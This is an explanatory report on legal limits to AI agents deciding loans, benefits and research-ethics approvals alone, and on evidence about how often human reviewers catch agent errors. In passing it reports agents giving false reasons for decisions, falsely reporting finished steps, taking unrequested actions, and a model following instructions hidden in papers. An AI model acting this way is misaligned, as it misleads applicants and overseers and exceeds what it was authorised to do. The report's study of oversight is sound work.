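A US lender can generally let a computer refuse a loan without human review. But federal credit rules known as Regulation B require the lender to tell applicants its decision, normally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. After a refusal, the lender must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't specific enough.

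The reasons must describe the factors that the lender actually considered. This is difficult for agents based on language models, which can produce a plausible explanation that had little to do with their choice. An agent might write "insufficient income" after rejecting someone because it couldn't read a bank statement. The lender would then send a false reason, and the applicant might waste months trying to raise their income. The split design described earlier would reduce this risk if a fixed program made the decision and generated the reason codes.

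Broker-dealers are firms that buy and sell securities for customers or for themselves. FINRA, the industry body that oversees them, requires them to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities laws and FINRA's rules. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warns that AI agents may act without human validation, exceed their authority, or take a series of steps that is hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where a person should be involved, monitor what agents can access, track their actions and limit what they can do.

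The report doesn't create a new duty to approve each action. But under an older, stricter FINRA rule, a qualified supervisor must specifically approve or disapprove, in writing, a customer's account for options trading. Options can cause large losses, so a wrong approval may hurt the customer more than a wrong refusal.

Other rules give people notice or a way to object. California's privacy regulator has adopted regulations on automated decisions that cover businesses above a certain size or with certain kinds of data activity. From January 2027, these businesses must tell people before using automated decision-making technology for significant decisions about loans, housing, education, employment or healthcare. People can opt out unless an exception applies, such as when the business lets them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

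These regulations define human involvement much as the ICO does. The person must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. If someone meets all three conditions, the automated-decision duties don't apply. The regulations cover decisions to provide a service as well as decisions to deny it, but they apply only to businesses, so they wouldn't cover a public housing-benefit agency.

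Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. The original text required organisations to tell people when AI played a substantial part in an important decision about them. After an adverse decision, people could learn the main reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 and revisited the text in their 2026 session, so organisations have to work from the current version rather than summaries of the 2024 law.

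State rules may also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a successful court challenge could stop a state from enforcing it.

### Should only refusals need a person?

Medicare Advantage rules require a clinician to review refusals but not approvals. Colorado's original right of appeal also applied only to adverse decisions. The housing-benefit agency could do the same by letting "eligible" marks take effect without review and sending every "ineligible" mark to a caseworker.

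The earlier error rates support that choice as a way to use limited staff. The table adds two invented figures, a review cost of 10 per file and a year's benefit worth 3,600 per household. It assumes that reviewers catch every error.

| | "Ineligible" marks | "Eligible" marks |
|---|---|---|
| Files to review | 1,220 | 8,780 |
| Wrong marks | 270 | 50 |
| Files read per error found | 4.5 | 176 |
| Cost of review | 12,200 | 87,800 |
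| A year's benefit at stake | 972,000 withheld | 180,000 overpaid |

A caseworker finds an error almost 40 times as often among the refusals. The harm also falls on different people. A wrongly refused family may lose its home, while the cost of a wrong approval is initially spread across the agency's budget.

However, the agency may still have reason to review approvals. Reviewing all of them would cost 87,800 and could prevent overpayments of 180,000, so it would pay for itself if caseworkers caught about half of the errors. If applicants' hidden instructions produced another 49 wrong approvals, catching about a quarter would be enough. Appeals won't reveal wrong approvals, since people who receive money by mistake have little reason to appeal.

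Wrong approvals can also hurt the people who receive them. SNAP rules generally require states to pursue overpayments even when the agency made the mistake, and the UK government can recover Universal Credit overpayments caused by its own errors. A household that honestly reported its income could be overpaid 300 a month for a year, spend it on rent, and then owe 3,600. Approving a loan that the borrower can't repay does similar damage.

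The case for reviewing only refusals is stronger in health insurance than in housing benefit. A doctor has usually requested the treatment before the insurer's agent sees the request, so a qualified person already supports it. Wrong approvals still cost money and may lead to unnecessary treatment. Housing-benefit applicants prepare their own claims, so an agent may approve one that nobody independent has checked.

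In some processes, the institution considers the people it accepts more carefully than those it rejects. The ICO found that a hiring manager may weigh a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but reject another with a click because of a low automated score. An employer could truthfully say that managers were involved in all its hires, even though nobody had properly considered most applicants. A rule requiring human review only for refusals would correct this imbalance.

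A rule that requires human review only for refusals also has to define refusals broadly. Otherwise, an agent could approve too small an amount, demand one document after another or leave a claim unanswered, all without review. SB 1120 covers delays and modifications for this reason. For housing benefit, caseworkers should review reduced awards and expired claims as well as files marked "ineligible".

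The asymmetry is therefore a reasonable minimum, but it doesn't justify leaving approvals unchecked. The agency could have caseworkers review every refusal and the approvals most likely to be wrong, such as those involving irregular income or conflicting documents. If 1,000 such approvals contained half of the 50 errors, reviewing them would cost 10,000 and could prevent up to 90,000 in overpayments. Reviewing a random sample of the rest would help the agency find mistakes it hadn't anticipated. Under the ICO's draft guidance, approvals that no one reviewed would still be solely automated, so those applicants would need the UK's four safeguards.

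### What an agent may finish alone

The table covers only the rules described above. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, still apply, and research protocols have their own rules.

| Process | What the agent may finish alone | What a person must do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK benefit, loan or job decision without special category data | The whole decision, if the organisation has the legal power and provides the safeguards | Intervene when the affected person asks | *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* |
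| UK decision using health or other special category data | The whole decision only if a legal condition is met | Otherwise, be meaningfully involved before the decision takes effect | *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* |
| UK financial services | No fixed list; depends on the risk and the firm's controls | Oversee the system and manage its risks | FCA |
| SNAP eligibility | Collecting and checking documents, preparing a draft | A public employee interviews the applicant and decides | Federal SNAP law |
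| Medicare Advantage, medical necessity | An approval in full | A suitable clinician reviews any expected full or partial refusal | Federal Medicare regulations |
| California health insurance, medical necessity | Organising the file; approvals are less clear | A licensed professional decides on any denial, delay or change | SB 1120 |
| Firing in California | Preparatory work | Take part in the firing decision | California's September 2026 law |
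| US consumer credit | Approval or refusal | No general duty to review; the lender must give specific reasons for a refusal | Regulation B |
| US broker-dealers | Depends on the activity and the firm's supervision | Supervise; approve or disapprove options accounts | FINRA rules |
| Significant decisions by businesses under California's privacy law | The decision, after notice and subject to opt-out rights | Hear appeals if the business uses the appeal exception | California's automated-decision regulations |
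| Important decisions in Colorado | The decision, with notice | Review appeals against adverse decisions where feasible | Colorado's AI law as passed in 2024; check the current text |

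## May an agent screen research protocols?

In the United States, a committee usually has to approve a research protocol, the detailed plan of a study, before the work starts. An agent may check whether a submission is complete, but the rules leave approval to the people on the committee. The rules are less specific about a step in between, deciding that a study is exempt from review.

Mistakes also affect different people than they do in housing benefit, where a wrongly refused tenant knows about the refusal and can appeal. If a committee wrongly approves a protocol, the harm falls on participants or animals rather than the applicant, and the participants may never learn that a reviewer missed something.

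### Who has to review and vote

*Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of committee. An institutional review board (IRB) protects people who take part in research. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews work with engineered genetic material, which could endanger staff, the public or the environment. An institutional animal care and use committee (IACUC) reviews research and teaching that involve animals.

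IRBs work under two sets of federal rules. The Common Rule (45 CFR 46) covers research on people that most federal agencies conduct or fund. The Food and Drug Administration's 21 CFR 56 covers clinical tests of the medicines, devices and other products that the FDA regulates. For animal research, 9 CFR 2.31 implements the Animal Welfare Act. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets the rules for IBCs in the NIH Guidelines.

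| Committee | Minimum membership | Who can approve a protocol |
|---|---|---|
| IRB (Common Rule and FDA) | Five, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution | A majority of those present at a meeting that most members attend, including a non-scientist. For some low-risk studies, the chair or one experienced member |
| IACUC (9 CFR 2.31) | Three, including a veterinarian and someone with no other tie to the institution | A majority of a quorum, or one qualified member if nobody asks for full review |
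| IBC (NIH Guidelines) | Five, including two unaffiliated people who represent the local community | The committee |

The single-member routes are the fastest, but they still need a person. In an IRB's expedited review, one member can approve a study or ask for changes, but only the full board can reject it. In an IACUC, every member receives a list of the proposed projects and can call for a full review. If nobody does, the chair can assign the protocol to one qualified member, who may approve it, ask for changes or pass it to the full committee. Montana State University's *Protocol Review Process* describes the same two routes.

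Unlike Medicare Advantage plans, research committees need a person for every approval, and more people for a rejection.

None of these rules mentions AI, but they describe members by their profession, experience, community ties and conflicts of interest, which makes sense only for people. Hosseini and colleagues know of no AI system that has served as a voting member, but they want regulators to state that AI can't vote or count towards a quorum. The US government has been revising the NIH Guidelines, so an institution should check the current version before relying on the table.

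Committees do some of their work in person. The policy that applies to federally funded animal research requires an IACUC to inspect all of the institution's animal facilities at least once every six months, according to OLAW's *Semiannual Program Review and Facility Inspection Checklist* (2026). OLAW is the NIH office that oversees laboratory animal welfare. A web-operating agent could prepare the inspection forms, but it can't look at the cages to check whether any are too small.

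### Completeness checks and exemptions

The federal rules don't specify who must check that a submission is complete, so institutions decide. At one State University of New York college, the IACUC's chair checks the form and may return it for corrections before a veterinarian sees it, according to SUNY ESF's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee*. At St. Cloud State University, the manager of the animal facility gives the first feedback.

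An agent could do much of this work. It could open each submission in the portal, check for the consent form, the recruitment flyer and the researchers' training certificates, and compare the number of participants in the protocol with the number in the application. It would then send the researcher a list of gaps. A mistake usually delays a study by a few days, but the delay can be longer. St. Cloud State University's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)* meets monthly and tells researchers to submit at least six weeks before a scheduled meeting, so a false report of a missing form could delay a study by a month.

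Exemptions are harder because the Common Rule doesn't specify who decides whether a study is exempt. The rule lists categories of research, such as many anonymous surveys, that don't need ordinary IRB review. The federal office that enforces the rule recommends that researchers not decide whether their own studies qualify, and many institutions give the job to IRB staff. In 2015, federal agencies proposed letting researchers enter the facts into an official web tool and rely on its answer, but they left the proposal out of the final rule in 2017.

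Under the Common Rule's text alone, an institution could probably let an agent make some exemption determinations, but not all. For example, a survey that collects sensitive answers that identify people may qualify for exemption only after a limited review by an IRB member. The FDA's rules have far fewer exemptions, so an agent could rarely make these determinations for trials of medicines.

Even a simple exemption can require judgement. Suppose a researcher surveys nurses about their drug use and records each nurse's ward and shift, but no names. An agent that looked only for names would call the survey anonymous. A person who knew the hospital might realise that one ward has only one night nurse, whose employer could identify her answers.

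A wrong exemption is also hard to discover. Suppose a university receives 1,000 requests for exemption a year, 50 of which don't qualify, and an agent catches 90% of those. Five studies would go ahead without the review they needed, and the researchers would have no reason to complain. If the agent could only propose an exemption, an IRB staff member would have a chance to catch those five.

### How the UK divides the work

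The UK's research ethics committees are made up of professionals and lay members, most of them volunteers. A committee gives an opinion on whether a study is ethical, and some studies, including trials of medicines, legally need a favourable opinion. The Health Research Authority (HRA) runs the system in England and works with the other UK nations. The *UK REC Policy document* (28 April 2026) sets out when the law requires committee review. It coincided with new clinical trials rules, so older descriptions of the system may be out of date.

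In the UK, the HRA and the Medical Research Council already offer online questionnaires that tell researchers whether their project counts as research and whether it needs review by a health service committee. The questionnaires are fixed decision trees, so the same answers always give the same result, but they depend on the researcher describing the project correctly. An agent that read the protocol and filled in the questionnaire would save the researcher some of that work, but it would add its own reading errors.

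HRA's *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research* for 2026–28 lists clarifying which AI projects count as research, and so need review, as one of its priorities. This is a separate question from whether AI may do the reviewing.

### What the tests measured

In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (2025), Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o at Hokkaido University in Japan. They used one mock protocol for a cancer drug trial and its consent form. Four customised versions of ChatGPT each extracted one type of information, and the researchers ran each version ten times with each model, for 80 runs in all. One person then compared the results with the documents.

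| Information extracted | GPT-4o fully accurate | GPT-4 fully accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Aims and background | 80% | 30% |
| Study design | 100% | 100% |
| Risks and benefits, from the protocol | 100% | 100% |
| Risks and benefits, from the consent form | 100% | 100% |

The remaining results for aims and background were partially accurate. The instructions told the models which numbered sections contained the risks and benefits, so the perfect scores show that the models could summarise a passage they had been pointed to, but not that they would notice a risk missing from it. Ten successes in ten runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, and that estimate applies only to this one document.

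Fukataki and colleagues also rated both models' reproducibility as "high" for every type of information. They defined "high" as at least eight of the ten outputs being fully or partially consistent with the protocol, and did not measure how closely the outputs matched one another. They gave GPT-4 this rating for aims and background even though only three of its ten answers were fully accurate.

The instructions made a large difference. The customised version found the same two benefits to participants every time, but GPT-4o listed between three and eight when given a general request to extract the benefits, including lower costs and a better quality of life. A committee that relied on such a list might think the protocol promised participants more than it did. The models also sometimes shortened "trastuzumab BS", a biosimilar version of the drug, to "trastuzumab". They struggled with PDFs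 that had complex layouts or stored text as images.

Fukataki and colleagues did not compare the models with human reviewers, and they did not test ethical judgement. They present the work as the first phase of a tool that would support a committee rather than replace it.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* is closer to a real completeness check. It tested whether three AI tools could compare participant information sheets with the standards of the UK's Health Research Authority. Each tool answered 32 standard questions about six clinical trial applications, and two reviewers rated the answers without knowing which tool had written them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate and found the most departures from the guidance, though the comparison doesn't show how many it missed. It took about 7 minutes, compared with 14 for ChatGPT and 23 for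 Microsoft's Copilot. The reviewers rated 77.6% of Claude's answers "very good" and the rest lower.

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh used OpenAI and Gemini models to look for common errors in animal research protocols submitted for IACUC review. Hosseini and colleagues report that the systems' average precision was 80% or higher. The systems had difficulty reading and comparing tables, including those that classify drugs and the animals' pain and distress. This weakness is serious because an animal's pain category affects what the researchers must do to relieve or justify its suffering. People still reviewed every protocol after the AI screened it.

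### Why precision can't show that screening is safe

Precision is the share of a tool's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of all real errors that the tool flags. A tool can have high precision because it flags only the obvious cases.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 animal protocols contain an error. The two invented tools below have the same precision.

| | Cautious tool | Thorough tool |
|---|---|---|
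| Protocols flagged | 50 | 225 |
| Flags that are correct | 40 | 180 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Recall | 20% | 90% |
| Protocols with errors that the tool misses | 160 | 20 |

If people read all 1,000 protocols anyway, as they do in Pittsburgh, either tool might save them some time. If they read only the flagged ones, the cautious tool would let 160 faulty protocols through and the thorough tool would let 20 through. An institution can't tell from the 80% figure which tool it has.

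To measure recall, someone has to search for errors in protocols that the tool did not flag. A random sample of 100 of these would contain about 17 faulty protocols with the cautious tool and about three with the thorough one. The institution should also count serious errors separately, because a tool could reach 90% recall by finding every missing signature and none of the wrong pain categories.

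### Evidence from 2026

*More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (2026) tested people and a model on an even simpler question. The researchers and ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking each looked for statements about ethics review in papers from a data visualisation conference. Leaving aside partial and borderline cases, the person and the model completely disagreed 25 times on the 2025 papers. The person was right 14 times and the model 11. At least one statement was easy to miss because it appeared only in a figure.

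This was a search of published papers, so it is weak evidence of how well the person or the model would review a protocol. But it shows the value of a second reader that makes different mistakes. The researchers would have kept 11 errors if they had relied on the person alone and 14 if they had relied on the model alone. Someone had to check each disagreement to find out which was right.

Other studies have tested language models on related tasks. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse*, Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues (2026) used a language model to assess whether participants' consent covers further use of their data. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* gave five models the same 60 medical dilemmas three times each, to measure whether each model's answers were consistent and whether they matched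 those of the other models. A committee could run the same test on its own closed protocols before choosing a tool.

All these tests gave a model text to read or a question to answer. None had an agent sign in to a submission portal, open the attachments, and return or forward an application. Lee, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI*, searched the literature up to July 2026 and found no AI system designed for, or validated through, a device-trial submission to Taiwan's regulator. Their search covered a narrower field than ethics review, but it also suggests that agents have not been tested on real submissions. An institution that wanted an agent to work in its portal would therefore have to allow for both the reading errors measured here and the browser errors described earlier, such as skipped attachments and false reports of success.

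### Can people delegate ethical review?

Hosseini and colleagues argue that people must always make the final decision. Their first reason is that a committee has to make value judgements, such as whether a scientific benefit justifies an animal's distress. A language model can write a plausible answer without understanding what makes a study ethical, and it can't take moral responsibility for the result.

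Their second reason is that protocols and committee decisions usually stay unpublished. If an AI system introduces an error into a journal article, other scientists can find it and the journal can retract the article. An error in a protocol may remain hidden until it hurts someone, or even afterwards. They give the example of Ellen Roche, a volunteer who died in a trial at Johns Hopkins University after the investigator and the IRB failed to find enough of the literature on the study drug's risks.

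To help overstretched review committees, Mann, Earp, Seah and colleagues propose language models adapted to each committee's past decisions and local policies, with audits and human oversight. Seah told Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*, that some US IRB offices consist of one person and that delays can push researchers to rush their studies. The models could find missing information, draft a preliminary review and compare a proposed decision with earlier ones. In the interview *Chat-IRB*, a member of the group adds that such a system could prompt a committee to reconsider or better justify a decision that departs from precedent.

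Despite their different conclusions, neither group wants an AI system to approve a study. Hosseini and colleagues accept that AI could compare similar applications or, once a person has chosen the type of review, check that the required documents are present. The two groups disagree mainly about when the committee should see the AI's work. Mann's group would use AI before the members review a protocol, which could save them time. Hosseini and colleagues prefer to use it afterwards, because an early AI summary could influence the members or replace their own reading. It might then catch errors but would save little work.

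Human committees are inconsistent, which complicates both positions. Fukataki and colleagues describe Japanese boards whose comments range from well-organised assessments to "no issues". A review of studies on animal ethics committees, cited by Hosseini and colleagues, found that judgements about harm and benefit varied widely with the committee's membership and the members' experience. According to PCRM's *Audit Published in Research Integrity and Peer Review Identifies Key Failings* (2025), another review found that IACUCs give animals surprisingly little protection and that researchers seldom search for alternatives to using them. PCRM campaigns against animal research, so its summary is worth checking against the review itself.

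Hosseini and colleagues take this variation as evidence that the decisions depend on human values and discussion. That may be true of some of the variation, since two committees can reasonably disagree about how much discomfort a study justifies. But if only one committee notices a dangerous dose, the other has made a mistake. The secrecy of protocols also hides human errors, so nobody can assume that the current error rate is low. Hosseini and colleagues point out that authors, editors and reviewers all missed errors in AI-assisted articles that journals later retracted, and a person making the final decision on a protocol can miss errors in the same way.

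The inconsistency doesn't prove Mann's case either. A model trained on a committee's past decisions might make the committee more consistent by repeating its mistakes. Grohmann's *EthicAlly* (2025) gives the example of a committee biased against interviews and other qualitative methods. A tool trained on its decisions would reproduce the bias, and a warning about departures from precedent would discourage the committee from correcting it. Grohmann also notes that a model may assess the same proposal differently each time, as people do.

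Seah mentions another weakness in relying on human reviewers. A doctor who uses a diagnostic tool has the medical training to question it, but many IRB members have no formal training in ethics and may find it hard to challenge a model's confident ethical argument. Automation bias could make this worse.

Responsibility is therefore a stronger argument than accuracy for leaving the decision to humans. No study described here has compared committees with and without an AI tool on protocols with known problems, which would be needed to show that either arrangement protects participants better. Until one does, the known weaknesses of human review are a good reason to have an AI tool read protocols alongside the committee, but not to have it replace the human reviewers.

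Overload also has other remedies. The HRA reports that a UK committee reviewed a trial of an Ebola-type vaccine in five days under a fast-track scheme. A committee can't treat every study as an emergency, but the example shows that people can review a study quickly when it has priority. Critics quoted in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* (Zhao, 2025) worry about the use of AI by commercial IRBs, which review protocols for a fee. Seah expects these companies to adopt it first because they have the means to build such tools quickly.

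Confidentiality limits all these plans. Protocols can name a small community that the published article will not identify, or give the room numbers of animal laboratories that have faced threats. An agent that reads the portal through an outside company's model sends this information to that company. Hosseini and colleagues favour tools hosted by the institution, although the staff and computers these require could use up the savings. Confidentiality also helps explain why the evidence is so thin. Fukataki and colleagues used mock documents because they considered it inappropriate to upload real ones to a cloud service.

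### When one model writes and reviews

Researchers already use AI to write protocols. Northeastern University's *Leveraging AI for Easier IRB Submissions* gives them prompts for Anthropic's Claude to draft summaries and recruitment materials, and another to "pre-review" the whole submission against IRB rules. The pre-review can help a researcher find a missing section, and Northeastern's IRB still receives the application. But if the IRB also used Claude for screening, the same model could write the text, check it for the researcher and check it again for the IRB.

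These checks would not be independent. Suppose a draft omits ten risks it should mention. A separate reviewer who catches 90% of omissions would miss one, but a reviewer with exactly the same knowledge gaps as the drafter would miss all ten, however often it repeated the check. Hosseini and colleagues warn that models from the same company could create overly favourable feedback in this way.

The direct evidence is limited. In *Leveraging AI Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Trial Proposals in Dermatology*, language models wrote trial proposals, and both people and models scored them. The human scorers rated ChatGPT-o1's the most accurate of the model-written proposals, while the AI scorers ranked ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek R1 highest. Both groups agreed on the most and least comprehensive proposals. This agreement is a reason not to dismiss AI scoring altogether, but it doesn't show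 that the scorers would notice a risk that every proposal left out. There is further reason for caution because GPT-5-mini was lenient towards rejected conference papers and followed instructions hidden in them.

A committee can't manage the risk unless it knows which model the researcher used, and institutions differ on whether they ask. The University of Michigan's IRB application form classifies AI help with a section of the protocol as a "supporting task" that triggers no further questions. The university's guidance, *AI Use in Human Research Studies*, also excludes protocol development. San Diego State University's *Using AI in Human Subjects Research* requires the lead researcher to check any consent document that AI creates. Emplify Health-Gundersen, an American health system, has added questions about AI-written protocols to its application form.

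These policies cover researchers but not committees. Seah told Kusterbeck in November 2025 that no existing guidance specifically addressed AI in ethics review, and that IRBs were not yet using generative AI for it. An institution that introduces a screening agent will probably have to write its own rules on which tasks the agent may finish and who checks them.

Thomas Harter, who chairs the IRB at Emplify Health-Gundersen, says researchers may assume that the IRB will catch their errors, while the IRB assumes that the researchers have made sure the science is sound. This problem exists even without a screening agent, but if both sides also rely on the same model, neither may look at the original evidence.

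In Ellen Roche's case, the warnings about the drug were in papers from the 1950s, which the investigator's database search did not reach. A model that missed those papers while drafting the protocol would probably miss them again when reviewing it. A model from another company might do better, but only if it had access to the older papers. For a high-risk study, the committee would need someone to search for the drug's hazards without starting from the protocol's summary.

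## Does human review catch the agent's errors?

In four studies from 2026, people checking an agent's work caught between 14% and 60% of its errors, dangerous commands or unrequested actions. None of the studies took place in a benefits office, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well caseworkers would do. Still, they are low enough that the housing-benefit agency can't assume that someone who reviews a wrong mark will correct it.

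### Accepting wrong advice

One way to measure automation bias is to ask people for their own answer, show them the AI's answer, and count how often they switch. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) does this for a pathology task, with 560 assessments by medical experts. In 67 of them, the experts switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38.

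Those 38 cases are about 7% of the 560 assessments. This percentage understates the danger of wrong advice, because the AI was right in some of the assessments. Time pressure did not change the percentage but made the resulting errors more severe. If benefits work is similar, hurried caseworkers would accept about as many wrong figures as unhurried ones, but those figures would be further off.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Many office systems make corrections take extra work. If the portal requires one click to confirm a mark but a written justification to overturn it, reviewers have an incentive to confirm it. The agency could ask for a short reason either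 way.

The evidence is mixed. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the US military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Reviewers can therefore introduce errors as well. The housing-benefit agent correctly flags 950 ineligible applicants, and if caseworkers overturned 5% of those flags, they would approve about 48 people who don't qualify.

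Expertise probably helps reviewers catch errors. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks from their own field, whereas many of the nine used paid online workers with little reason to check carefully. Caseworkers know the rules and have a stake in the result, so they may do better than the online workers. But the experts in the pathology study still gave up correct answers.

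### Do explanations help?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people who checked a browser agent's work, so it is the closest of these experiments to the housing-benefit example. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether the agent's finished answers were right. Half the answers were wrong. For every task, the participants saw the usual list of steps and screenshots, and for some tasks they also saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

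Accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%. The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that accuracy rose only because they rejected two fewer correct answers. With the checklist, people who found an error took 230 seconds instead of 271, but those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident, averaging 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale. Twelve participants are too few for a precise estimate, but there's no sign here that a better explanation helped people catch more errors.

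The checklist relied on the agent's own account, so the participant saw a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. In an earlier test by the same researchers, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed this, although the cart held only two.

The participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. A caseworker could confirm that 2,310, 2,310 and 2,490 average 2,370 without noticing that one payslip belongs to the applicant's brother. Showing the payslips next to the three figures would be more useful than having the agent write a longer justification.

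### Errors that look like finished work

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers planted a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). When participants missed a defect and rated their confidence that the work met all the requirements, they chose 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

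An agency therefore can't rely on caseworkers to say when they need more time. Time spent was a better indicator of whether participants had caught a defect. They took 10.8 minutes on average when they caught it and 5.8 when they missed it. This doesn't prove that slowing people down would help, since finding a defect also creates work. But a caseworker who gets through 40 files in an eight-hour day has at most 12 minutes for each, even if they do nothing else.

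Skill in the subject mattered more than familiarity with AI. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with agents made no measurable difference. On this evidence, the agency should choose reviewers who know the benefit rules well, even if they have never used an agent.

Feedback may also help. Participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results, though practice could explain part of the gain. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The samples are small, but people's attention may fade quickly once the agent seems to be working again.

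This problem is worse when errors are rare. More than one in five of the housing-benefit agent's "ineligible" marks are wrong, so an office that reviews them all encounters about one error a day. Only one in 176 of the "eligible" marks is wrong, or about one a week for the whole office. A caseworker who has read 175 correct files has little reason to expect an error in the next one. The agency could add test files with known errors and tell caseworkers which ones they missed. This would keep errors from being too rare in the files they review, and it would measure the catch rate.

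### Approving without reading

An agent that asks for permission at every step also creates what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Anthropic describes the problem in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which is about its coding agent.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading them. To test this, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command partway through sessions with 1,053 paid testers. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared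 after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published this result to justify a change to its own product, which now uses an automated check by default in place of most approvals. The testers were also working in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so real caseworkers might be more careful. However, the decline during a session is harder to dismiss, and a caseworker who approves 40 marks a day would pass 50 approvals early on the second day.

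The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It can't replace a caseworker, though, because it looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or outside the permitted environment. It could miss a wrong "ineligible" mark, which is an ordinary entry in the right field.

Some users stop reviewing. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Interviews with software practitioners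 in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust.

People do better in some settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated agent that ran errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who reviewed each action individually stopped 59.6% of these overreaching actions and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

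Another group first wrote standing rules, such as "never" for deleting things or "ask" for spending money. This group stopped only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They set 81% of their rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. The study had a single author and no ethics review. Some people in the rules group joined later without random assignment, which makes the comparison between the groups less reliable.

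Among the people who had to approve each action, 79% refused to let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% refused to let it make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. They seem to have judged actions by whether they looked harmful rather than whether anyone had authorised them. An unjustified "eligible" mark looks more like the phone call than the public post, so reviewers may approve it too.

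Sometimes an approval request doesn't contain enough information for any reviewer to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the relevant facts may lie elsewhere, such as in the agent's earlier actions. It also cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the agent carries out. A caseworker who has approved a mark should therefore see what the portal stored.

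### A case where review worked

In *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework* (Lu, Burke and colleagues, 2026), people searched hospital records for skin reactions to a type of cancer treatment. The task resembles benefits screening because the evidence is scattered across many documents and the reviewer must answer yes or no. One pair of reviewers read the notes of 160 patients without help. Another pair also saw a language model's proposed answer. A dermatologist's own review supplied the correct answers.

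| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a reaction whom reviewers found | 79% | 91% |
| Patients without a reaction whom reviewers cleared | 87% | 92% |
| Agreement between the two reviewers | 76.5% | 92.6% |

The assisted reviewers also did better than the model alone, which found 82% of the reactions in a separate test on 100 patients. So the reviewers did more than pass on the model's answers.

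Several conditions probably helped. A specialist trained the reviewers and had them practise on sample cases. The system showed them the passages in the notes that each proposed answer was based on, so they could check the evidence without searching for it. They could change the answer, and real reactions were common enough that they had to expect either result.

The study had only two people in each group, so the difference could partly reflect who they were. The reviewers estimated that a review took 15 minutes without the system and 10 with it, a saving of a third, although Lu and colleagues say the system halved the time. The result also isn't typical. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

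Another approach is for the person and the AI to judge each case independently, and then to combine their judgements. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues that this is more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. At the housing-benefit agency, a caseworker would decide a file before seeing the agent's mark, and a colleague would settle any disagreement. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 5% of eligible applicants and their errors are unrelated to the agent's, they would repeat only about 14 of its 270 wrong refusals. In practice they would repeat more, because some files confuse both caseworkers and the agent.

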